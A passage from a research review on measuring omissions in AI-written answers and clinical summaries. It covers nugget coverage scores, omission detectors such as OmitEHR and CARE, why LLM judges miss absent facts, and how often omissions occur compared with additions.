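Scores depend heavily on which list of nuggets is used. On the same 25 questions, the median score falls by two-thirds when models write the nuggets instead of people. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reports an even larger drop for its own system, from 0.461 to 0.077. A coverage score alone is therefore a poor measure of how complete an answer is. Comparisons between systems are more reliable. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found that fully automatic nugget scores ranked systems in much the same order as human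 assessors did.

Even a sound ranking by coverage may not match what readers want. In the 2026 track, assessors compared reports from two of Zendel and colleagues' systems on the 17 rubric questions and preferred the system with lower coverage on 13 of them. Its reports were shorter and easier to read, though the data can't show that this was the reason. On the other 25 questions, assessors wrote their own nuggets before comparing the reports, and they favored the system with higher coverage, though the difference was not statistically significant. People may notice missing facts more when they have just listed what a report should include, but the difference in questions could also explain the result.

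Coverage also rose with answer length, with an average correlation of 0.42 on the rubric questions and 0.72 with nuggets written by models. Longer answers have room for more facts, and nugget scores don't penalize padding.

### Learning from clinicians' past choices

Lin and colleagues trained OmitEHR on doctors' choices about what to include in summaries of hospital stays. For 5,000 admissions to one hospital system, they had GPT-5-mini compare each of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes with the clinician's summary. About 36% of the sentences were reflected in the summary at least indirectly. A small model then learned to predict which sentences these would be, so OmitEHR doesn't need a clinician's summary for a new patient. A language model checks only the 100 most salient sentences for coverage in the summary being evaluated, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents per summary.

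Two board-certified clinicians compared OmitEHR with a system in which GPT-5-mini judged salience. For each of 25 admissions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had summarized, they reviewed the top ten candidate omissions from each system, without knowing which system had produced them.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
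| Confirmed by both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with an omission both confirmed | 24 | 12 |

On average, OmitEHR found 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for the method it was compared with. This is good evidence that the summaries left out things clinicians care about, but weaker evidence that OmitEHR is better at identifying salient content in general, because the two methods did not differ significantly on 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled by hand.

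The clinicians also often disagreed. They gave the same verdict on 72% of OmitEHR's candidates (Cohen's kappa = 0.43). Clinicians who rejected a candidate usually did so because it wasn't important enough, not because the summary already contained it. Lin and colleagues included no decoys, such as sentences the summary did cover, so it isn't clear how readily the clinicians would have confirmed any plausible candidate.

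Nobody knows how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because finding out would mean reading about 580 sentences per admission. It probably missed many, since on average the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those labelled salient, and the rest never reached the coverage check. The clinicians also saw only the first ten of about 25 candidates per summary.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, limiting the share of omissions missed, however much reading that requires. A judge model rates each source sentence five times as essential (1), relevant (0.5) or not relevant (0), and CARE averages the ratings. If the liver-injury sentence got four ratings of "essential" and one of "relevant", its importance would be 0.9. CARE scores the answer's coverage of each sentence in the same way. It flags a sentence if its importance and its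 lack of coverage both reach their thresholds.

Bedi and colleagues use documents with known omissions to set the thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, the flags miss at most 15% of the omissions in a document on average. They have to set the two thresholds together. When they set the importance threshold alone and then added one for coverage, the share missed rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the dataset.

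The guarantee held in tests on five datasets, but CARE flagged too much of the text in long documents. It flagged 29% of the sentences in conversations between doctors and patients, or about 15 per conversation. In the longest hospital records it flagged 66%, or 236 of 359, so a clinician might as well read the whole record. OmitEHR's fixed limit avoids this problem but doesn't show what it has missed.

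The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels, which GPT-5 produced with a human-written summary as a guide. Two clinicians labelled some of the same documents. On the conversations, their agreement with each other (F1) was 0.91 for both importance and coverage, but only 0.72 for omissions. An omission depends on both judgments, so disagreeing about either one can change the verdict. CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions in these conversations according to one clinician's labels and 21%, above the 15% limit, according to the other's.

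CARE seems to bring more omissions to clinicians' attention. In 75 reviews by three clinicians, those working without it highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With it, the clinicians and the software together identified 79.0% in the same amount of time, but that figure includes every omission CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The clinicians' own highlights rose only to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. According to an automated check, editing removed about as many omissions without CARE as with it. There is no evidence yet that patients' summaries end up more complete.

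MED-OMIT, which Schumacher and colleagues published in 2025, measures the importance of an omitted fact by its consequences. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the system extracts atomic facts from a conversation between doctor and patient and finds those missing from the AI-written note. It then weights each missing fact by how much it affects a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. This gives a concrete reason for calling a fact important, but a fact can matter without changing the diagnosis. For example, a patient's lack of transport home might affect the whole plan of care but receive no weight.

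### How a high support rate can hide a thin answer

A system can raise its support rate by making fewer claims. One of Zendel and colleagues' systems did this by accident. It had written a 922-word report on the rules for using AI in hiring. When a review step prompted it to add a citation to the opening sentence, the system returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the finished report. That report had zero coverage, but its support rate was 100% if the new citation was good.

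The developers of SAFE, the extractor described earlier, proposed a score called F1 at K to prevent this. Here *K* is the number of supported facts that a reader would want:

- **Precision** = supported claims / all claims. This is the support rate.
- **Recall at K** = supported claims / *K*, up to a maximum of 1.
- **F1 at K** = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K).

Suppose a short answer makes 4 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 24, of which 18 are supported.

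| | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 | Recall at 4 | F1 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100% | 20% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Long answer | 75% | 90% | 82% | 100% | 86% |

The short answer has higher precision, but the long one has a much higher F1 if readers want 20 facts. If they want only four, the short answer has the higher F1. The result depends heavily on *K*, the number of facts readers want, and often no value is obviously right.

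Recall at K also counts facts regardless of their importance. An answer could score 90% with 18 supported details about the design of the migraine trial and nothing about liver injury. Replacing recall at K with coverage of a list of salient facts fixes this. If an answer correctly reports only the enrolment and the 2.1 days, its precision is 100%. It contains one of the two most salient facts, so its coverage is 50% and the combined F1 is 67%.

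A simpler remedy is to report the number of supported claims alongside the rate. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested language models that explain credit card recommendations calculated by another program. A checker removes every claim that cites the wrong type of evidence, or that cites evidence, names or numbers not in the program's output. GPT-4o-mini wrote each explanation twice, once with the full evidence and once with only a brief summary.

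| GPT-4o-mini | Claims that passed | Passing claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the full evidence | 19.7% | 1.60 |
| With a brief summary | 26.1% | 1.29 |

With less evidence, the model wrote shorter and safer explanations, so a larger share of its claims passed, but users got fewer passing claims. Something similar happened when Gupta sent failed claims back to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for correction. The share of claims that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the number of passing claims per answer fell from 7.15 to 6.67 because the model made fewer claims overall. These pass rates don't measure how many claims were true, because the checker could reject a correct figure for being written as 2400.0 instead of 2400.00, and it didn't check everything in the prose.

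### When every claim is true and the answer misleads

Some omissions make an answer misleading as well as less informative. Suppose an answer about the migraine trial reads, in full, "In a trial of 412 adults with migraine, those who took the drug had 2.1 fewer headache days a month than those who took a placebo." The source supports every word, but a patient would probably conclude that the drug is worth taking, and might not if the answer had mentioned the liver injuries.

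*Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement whose speaker intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. In its example, a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's digital census leaves out that the government would supply them. Such an omission by a language model has the same effect on the reader, even if it is unintentional.

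An omission makes an answer a half-truth, rather than just incomplete, if adding the missing fact would change what a reader concludes. Adding the liver injuries to the answer about the migraine drug could reverse a reader's decision, while adding the enrolment figure would make the answer more complete but change few readers' minds. An evaluator can test for this by writing down what a reader would conclude from the answer, then searching the source for anything that would weaken that conclusion. As in MED-OMIT, a fact is important if it changes a decision, but here the decision is the reader's.

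Ordinary fact-checking ends once a claim has support, so it doesn't look for what the claim leaves out. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) extends fact verification to half-truths. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this task to several AI agents with assigned roles. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a detector for misleading news that writes out the missing fact, while most earlier systems only labelled the type of omission. Writing out the fact should make the result easier for a person to check.

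Dey and Collomosse have a separate label, "undercutter", for evidence that supports a claim on its own but not once the reader knows the context. Their own system can't fix these cases, and they point out that the missing context may not be in the cited passage at all. If the liver injuries were only in the trial's safety report and the answer cited a news article that didn't mention them, even a perfect comparison with that article wouldn't reveal the omission. The evaluator would have to look for the safety report.

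## Why automatic judges overlook omissions, and what helps

Given a source and an answer, models are much worse at judging whether anything important is missing than at spotting content that shouldn't be there. Asking a model is still easier than writing a list of what the answer should contain, which is hard work.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of the task. It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines, which a short program could do. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the pull requests.

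Fu and colleagues tested whether three models could find deleted lines and inserted lines from Harry Potter. The models scored 30% to 74% on deletions from poems and 29% to 36% on deletions from code, but about 99.5% on insertions in poems and at least 86% on insertions in code. The comparison is a little unfair, because a line of Harry Potter stands out in a code change even without the original. But in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted lines written to resemble each kind of document, and newer models still found nearly all of the ones in code.

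Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to relate one part of a text to another. At each position, the model scores the rest of the text it has processed for relevance and draws most on the parts that score highest. This can pick out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the shortened version for the model to attend to.

To test this explanation, researchers put a placeholder reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score of three models rose from 47.5% to 65.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a placeholder also shows the model where to look, which would help with almost any difficulty in comparing texts. Placeholders aren't a practical remedy either, since anyone who knew where to put them would already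 have found the omissions.

Some newer models do much better. In *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rebuilt the benchmark and ran it on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 23% or 45% on code, depending on the prompt. With the better prompt, it found 99.9% of the deleted lines of code but listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. The agent had rerun batches that failed its quality checks, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones. Tong and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku were still far from perfect at finding deleted lines. Stray spaces inside words, which are common in text extracted from PDFs, made them worse on contracts and maths problems.

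A coding agent can avoid the difficulty of spotting omissions by writing a program to compare the two versions. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026) reports that a plain comparison program had an F1 score of 0.94 on omissions in transcripts of people reciting the Quran from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, running as coding agents, scored 0.95 and 0.93 at locating mistakes of all kinds.

Finding deleted lines is therefore close to solved when both versions are available. But an AI-written answer rewords and condenses its source, so a line-by-line comparison would report nearly everything as missing. Fu and colleagues warned that a model could solve their benchmark and still handle omissions of this kind badly.

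### Building notes with a known omission

Fox, Markham and colleagues studied this harder task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. AI scribes draft notes from medical consultations, and the usual automatic check is a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. To test whether judges notice omissions, the researchers needed notes that were missing a known fact.

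A clinician's note from the same consultation is an obvious answer key for finding omissions, but these notes often leave out facts themselves. Two public collections pair simulated consultations with clinicians' notes, and Fox and colleagues audited 98 of the notes against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Some notes also recorded a tentative remark, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", as a definite diagnosis. An evaluator that used these notes as the answer key would not notice when an AI-written note left out a fact that the clinician had also left out.

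Fox and colleagues therefore built the key from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and quoted the evidence for each. Three further model calls checked the list.
2. The researchers repaired the reference note until it agreed with the list. This became the clean note.
3. They made a flawed twin of the clean note by removing, adding or altering one fact.
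4. Models from different families checked the removals and rejected pairs in which the fact was still present or the note no longer read naturally.

The first step seems reliable, as the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had written down for a set of invented consultations. Removing a fact was harder, because about a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the final check.

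The finished benchmark has 500 pairs. In 298 of them the flawed note lacks a fact, and in 202 it contains an added or altered one. The main results use 495 of these.

### Comparing two notes and flagging one

**Paired discrimination** measures how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean version. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The best ordinary judge scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and tied in 41%, so its paired discrimination was 0.43 + 0.41/2 ≈ 0.63.

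A judge that does better than guessing on pairs can still be useless in practice, where it must decide whether to flag a single note without seeing a clean twin. The relevant figures are then **detection**, the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags, and the **false-alarm rate**, the share of clean notes that it flags. The same judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

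Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether to check only accuracy or also completeness, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether to ask once or eight times. Here are four of them.

| Design | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omitted | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
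| Accuracy, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Of the four designs, the one in the third row detects the most omissions, but it also flags almost a third of the clean notes.

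All eight used one model from the GPT family, which had to answer without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues repeated two designs with a Gemini model, the gap remained, at about 0.95 versus 0.55 for one design and 0.96 versus 0.68 for the other. But one of these judges flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean ones, so not every judge fails on single notes. The Gemini model couldn't run with reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the improvement.

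### Remedies that failed

Paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.50 with the weakest combination of the three choices to 0.63 with the strongest, and voting helped least. Even the strongest combination did not make the judge usable on single notes.

A judge that the researchers' company uses in production was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line from the prompt didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the line deleted. The judge still missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, which is too high.

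Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples and uses the mistakes to rewrite it. The best rewrite of the strongest judge's prompt improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations that GEPA hadn't used.

An earlier GEPA search produced a prompt that had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. It performed poorly at first, probably because reasoning was off and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for listing facts. With reasoning on and a higher limit, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.55 to 0.67. The search may have failed partly because it tested every prompt under settings that ruled out the best strategy.

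### Listing the facts first

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. In the invented migraine example, a better question would be "Does the answer report that six people taking the drug developed liver injury?" It asks whether something is present, which models are good at checking. If the judge says no, the liver injuries are a possible omission.

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which one call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and later calls check whether the note contains each fact. They compared the pipeline with judges that gave the whole note a single score, using 151 pairs that they had kept out of the prompt searches.

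| Method | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One score for the note | 0.570 |
| One score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
| One score, with the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on each fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

The list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. Both rows with a list in the prompt come from single runs, so the split is approximate. Reasoning also helps, but it doesn't close the gap between omissions and other errors, because it also makes the judge better at spotting added and altered content.

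The share of facts that a note contains is a poor way to combine the separate verdicts, because one missing fact in 38 lowers it by less than three percentage points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%, a difference that ordinary variation between notes easily hides. Fox and colleagues got better results by having another model call grade the severity of each fact, then flagging any note that lacked a critical one. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, compared with 7.6% using the share of facts.

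There is some evidence that the pipeline doesn't win just because it resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark. A cruder method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. One author, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which had given which verdict, the physician sided with the pipeline every time.

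### Two methods that work, up to a point

On all 495 pairs, Fox and colleagues compared the pipeline with the prompt from the earlier GEPA search. That prompt has the judge list and check the facts in a single call.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
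| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user sees | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The pipeline would flag about 74 of those 300 notes and 19 of the 700 clean ones. The single prompt would flag about 111 notes with omissions and 43 clean ones. The pipeline's flags are more often right and take less time to act on, because checking whether a note records a particular allergy is quicker than rereading the whole transcript. But even the single prompt, which catches more omissions, would miss about 189 of the 300.

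The difference in detection is fairly reliable. The false-alarm rates are less reliable because they come from three and seven flags among 112 clean notes. The researchers also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

If several notes come from the same consultation, they can share one list of facts, which cuts the pipeline's cost to about $0.14 per note. The single prompt's 36.9% detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs, but its listed price appears to be for one call, so the vote would also cost about $0.14. Single runs detected slightly more (38.6% to 41.0%) but raised false alarms on up to 9.8% of clean notes.

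The pipeline is also weak at detecting added or altered content, because inventing a fact doesn't remove any fact from the list. When its verdicts are averaged into a score, its paired discrimination on such content is 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt. The pipeline therefore needs a separate check for unsupported claims, much as CARE has separate detectors.

### When the missing fact is still there somewhere

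Neither method can find an omission when the note restates the missing fact elsewhere. For example, a note may no longer record an abnormal finding under "Examination" but still mention it when explaining the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes like this. The single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. The ordinary judges did no better.

It's debatable whether these are omissions, since someone who reads the whole note will find the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of 61 such pairs across the benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a reader can find the fact only by reading all of the note. They suggest checking each section separately, which would turn the problem into one of finding misplaced facts, but they haven't tested this.

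For most cited answers, a fact stated anywhere in the answer should count as covered. But its position matters when readers may stop early or read only one part. If the migraine answer recommends the drug in its first paragraph and mentions liver injury only under "Further reading", some patients will miss the warning even though the answer passes a coverage check.

### Whether physicians have the same blind spot

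Physicians also miss omissions, but apparently no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

This suggests that the gap is specific to AI judges. The evidence is indirect, though, because Fox and colleagues didn't test physicians on their own notes, and the physicians in the earlier study had no source document to compare the messages with. Their similar detection rates also don't show that the two AI methods are as good as a physician who has the transcript.

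### From clinical notes to cited web answers

Automatic judges probably overlook omissions in web answers too. Models miss them in poems, code and clinical notes, and Fox and colleagues report that DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found AI judges to be little better than chance at assessing whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. Search evaluation already uses the remedy in nugget scoring, which lists facts and checks whether the answer includes each one.

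Deciding which facts belong on the list is likely to be harder, because a web answer should use only a small part of its source pages. In Fox and colleagues' tests, this choice had a large effect. Letting the pipeline flag notes that lacked a merely "supporting" fact raised detection from 24.6% to 59.0%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.7% to 35.7%, because good notes often leave such facts out.

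Judging importance consistently requires clear rules. Two models that graded the same clinical details without a rubric barely agreed (kappa = 0.18). With a written rubric, agreement between a different pair of models was 0.66. A rubric for web answers would have to cover a wide range of topics, from drug safety to concert tickets.

The list itself can also have gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge proposed items with how well they list all the acceptable ones. In one family of models, the judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 as the models got larger, and the listing score rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Reviewing the list afterwards may not help much, because wrong items were six to seven times as easy to detect as missing ones. Extracting facts from a short transcript is evidently easier, given that 646 of 650 were recovered. Extracting them from eight web pages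 is likely to be somewhere in between in difficulty.

The published detection and false-alarm rates don't hold for new material. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes written by commercial scribes. Detection rose to 51.7% for the pipeline and 85.1% for the single prompt, but false alarms rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out more facts than the repaired ones, and some real notes counted as clean may have had omissions that the earlier review missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt's detection rate fell to 32.2% and its false-alarm rate to 5.2%. Anyone evaluating web answers would likewise have to set the threshold using hand-checked answers from the system being tested.

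## How often answers leave things out, compared with how often they add

In most studies that count both omissions and additions in the same texts, AI systems leave things out more often than they add things. An addition here is any claim that the source contradicts or doesn't address. The results range from about nine omissions per addition to almost equal numbers, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers counted. Nearly all of the counts come from medicine.

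### Summaries and consultation notes

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, report the widest gap between omissions and additions. Ten physicians tried a tool that summarizes patients' charts and commented on 147 of its summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. These counts aren't error rates, because the physicians wrote down only what they happened to notice. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could take in so little text that one summary covered only two notes. But it also left out facts from notes it had processed, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

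Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted errors more systematically. Emergency medicine residents compared 100 GPT-4 summaries with the doctors' notes behind them. They found relevant information missing from 47% of the summaries, information that wasn't in the notes in 42%, and a contradiction in 10%. In total, there were 64 omissions and 58 additions. Fifteen of the additions were details that GPT-4 had filled in where the hospital had removed identifying information from the notes, and excluding them leaves 43 additions against the 64 omissions.

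Lin and colleagues cite these two studies when they describe omissions as the more frequent failure in AI-written summaries. The first is a collection of comments, and the second shows only a small lead for omissions, so they are weak support for such a general claim.

The evidence is stronger for AI scribes. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real consultations into scripts, which residents and researchers read aloud to two commercial scribes. This study is separate from the one with planted errors. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes for errors. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other, which produced much more irrelevant or misplaced text.

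Fox and colleagues, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, give a range of 54% to 86.3% across three audits: their own, one by Anderson and colleagues (2025), and one by Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*.

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave seven commercial scribes the same eight consultations, performed by actors, and compared the notes with full transcripts. Omissions were the most common error for every product and made up 83.8% of all errors. Contradictions made up 8.3% and unaddressed claims 7.8%.

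The count in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is much larger but harder to interpret. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences, and according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate 3.45%. The two rates may not have the same denominator. If they do, there were about 2.3 omissions per hallucination. But a natural method is to count hallucinations as a share of the sentences in the note and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcript. In that case, if the transcripts had four times as many sentences as the notes, there were about nine omissions per hallucination.

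### Where additions are as common, or commoner

Additions can outnumber omissions when the system fills in a fixed form and so doesn't have to judge what is important. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists wore camera glasses while they took medication histories from simulated patients. A Gemini model then filled in 2,160 fields, such as the name and dose of each medicine. It made 36 wrong entries and left out 10 items.

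When the same model received only the audio, it made 52 wrong entries and 358 omissions. The share of medicine strengths and forms recorded correctly fell from 97% to 28%, presumably because people seldom read them aloud from the packet. Most of the omitted information was missing from the audio itself, so these weren't answer omissions in the usual sense. The same problem occurs in AI search when the system doesn't retrieve the right page.

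| Study | Texts checked | Omissions | Additions | Omissions per addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries | 46 | 5 | 9.2 |
| Williams and colleagues (GPT-4) | 100 emergency summaries | 64 | 58 | 1.1 |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 scribe notes | 88 | 20 | 4.4 |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 scribe notes | 83.8% of errors | 16.1% of errors | 5.2 |
| Menz and colleagues, with video | 2,160 fields | 10 | 36 | 0.3 |
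| Menz and colleagues, sound only | The same fields | 358 | 52 | 6.9 |

The figures for Biro and colleagues exclude 19 cases of irrelevant or misplaced text.

Weaker models also add more. Williams and colleagues ran the older GPT-3.5 on the same notes and found hallucinations in 64% of its summaries, omissions in 50% and contradictions in 36%. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025) tested seven small open models on hospital discharge reports. Each model produced between 100 and 261 unsupported or contradicted facts per 100 summaries.

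In treatment advice for strokes, omissions were about as common as hallucinations. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports omission and hallucination rates of 38.5% and 33.6% for single models, and 24.5% and 20.6% for a system of several agents.

Few studies outside medicine have counted omissions and additions. Khairy and colleagues found that most of the failures in meeting assistants were additions, but the questions were deliberately difficult.

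### Advice graded against a list

When a patient or doctor asks an AI system for advice, there may be no source text to compare the answer with. Researchers instead have physicians list what a good answer should include and what it should avoid.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025; not the Wu behind SourceCheckup), in *First, do NOHARM*, used 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as an error of commission. The share of cases with an error that could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 24 AI systems. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of these errors.

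Omissions may lead partly because of how the answers were graded. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often scored an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Saying too little is also dangerous in these cases, since recommending nothing at all would risk severe harm in 37% of them.

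*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, scored harm from omissions and harm from bad advice separately. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while harm from bad advice was below 0.5 for four of them and about 0.6 for the other two.

Agnoli and colleagues provide the best evidence on AI search. The health Overviews they assessed earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content.

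However, the physicians' lists make this result more likely. About 70% of the 41,180 criteria describe content to include, and the rest describe content to avoid. If Overviews failed both kinds equally often, and every criterion carried the same points, omissions would account for about 70% of the lost points. An answer also loses points for every listed item it leaves out, but usually loses none for a false statement the physicians hadn't anticipated.

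Additions weren't rare either. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overview made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases.

### How the importance threshold changes the count

Suppose the full report of the invented migraine trial contains 30 facts. A longer answer includes eight of them and makes two claims that the report doesn't support. The number of omissions depends on which facts the evaluator thinks the answer should have included.

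| Facts the answer should include | Number on the list | Omitted | Added | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Essential or important | 6 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Essential, important or useful | 12 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| All | 30 | 22 | 2 | 92% |

Every row has the same answer and the same number of additions. An evaluator could use this answer to argue that either additions or omissions are more common.

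This may partly explain why the published counts differ so much. Draper and colleagues counted clinical details that came up in the consultation but were missing from the note, which is a low threshold for an omission. Williams and colleagues counted a missing fact only if a reviewer thought it belonged in the summary, and found that omissions outnumbered additions by a much smaller margin.

Doctors' own notes can help set the threshold for counting an omission. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in an audit of 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same six cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. If a missing fact counted only when most doctors would have included it, some of the six omissions would probably no longer count.

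### Counting only serious errors

The fairest way to compare omissions with additions is to apply the same severity threshold to both. Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of unaddressed claims and 17.6% of contradictions. An addition was therefore more than three times as likely as an omission to be serious. But omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, so they still accounted for 60% of the serious ones.

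The ranking of products can also depend on how much more a serious error counts. An error rated 4 counts as much as 11 errors rated 2 under one of Draper and colleagues' two scoring formulas, but as much as two of them under the other.

Williams and colleagues found a different pattern, with omissions averaging 0.67 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, hallucinations 0.42 and contradictions 0.70. Many of the hallucinations were routine advice about follow-up that suited the patient but wasn't in the doctor's note. The most dangerous error was still a hallucination, in which GPT-4 gave a migraine patient's diagnosis as vertigo probably due to a stroke. One physician scored all the errors, so small differences between the averages mean little.

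### How strict verification hides omissions

Some audits count an error only after further reviewers have verified it. Fox and colleagues describe a census of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, in which 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. Biro and colleagues found errors in 70% of their notes. Fox and colleagues think their stricter method probably undercounts omissions.

Requiring reviewers to agree on each error is likely to remove more omissions than additions from the count. To confirm an addition, reviewers need to agree that a sentence in the note has no basis in the consultation. In the census, for example, two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. To confirm an omission, reviewers have to agree both that the fact is missing from the note and that it was important enough to include. The clinicians who tested OmitEHR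 often disagreed about which facts were important.

Suppose a first reviewer finds 60 omissions and 20 additions, a ratio of three to one. If a second reviewer confirms half of the omissions and 90% of the additions, 30 omissions and 18 additions remain, and the ratio falls to about 1.7 to one.

### Where omissions clearly lead

Omission is the most common error in notes by AI scribes. This was true of all nine products that Draper and colleagues and Biro and colleagues tested, and in the larger study omission was also the most common serious error. Omission is also the most common error in medical advice when judged against any of three separate lists of physicians' or researchers' criteria, though the size of its lead depends on what is on the list.

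In summaries of written records, omissions outnumber additions by a small margin, or the counts showing a larger one are unreliable. For web answers on subjects other than health, it is unknown which is more common. Xu and colleagues counted claims that the source doesn't address as "omissions", but this report classes them as additions.

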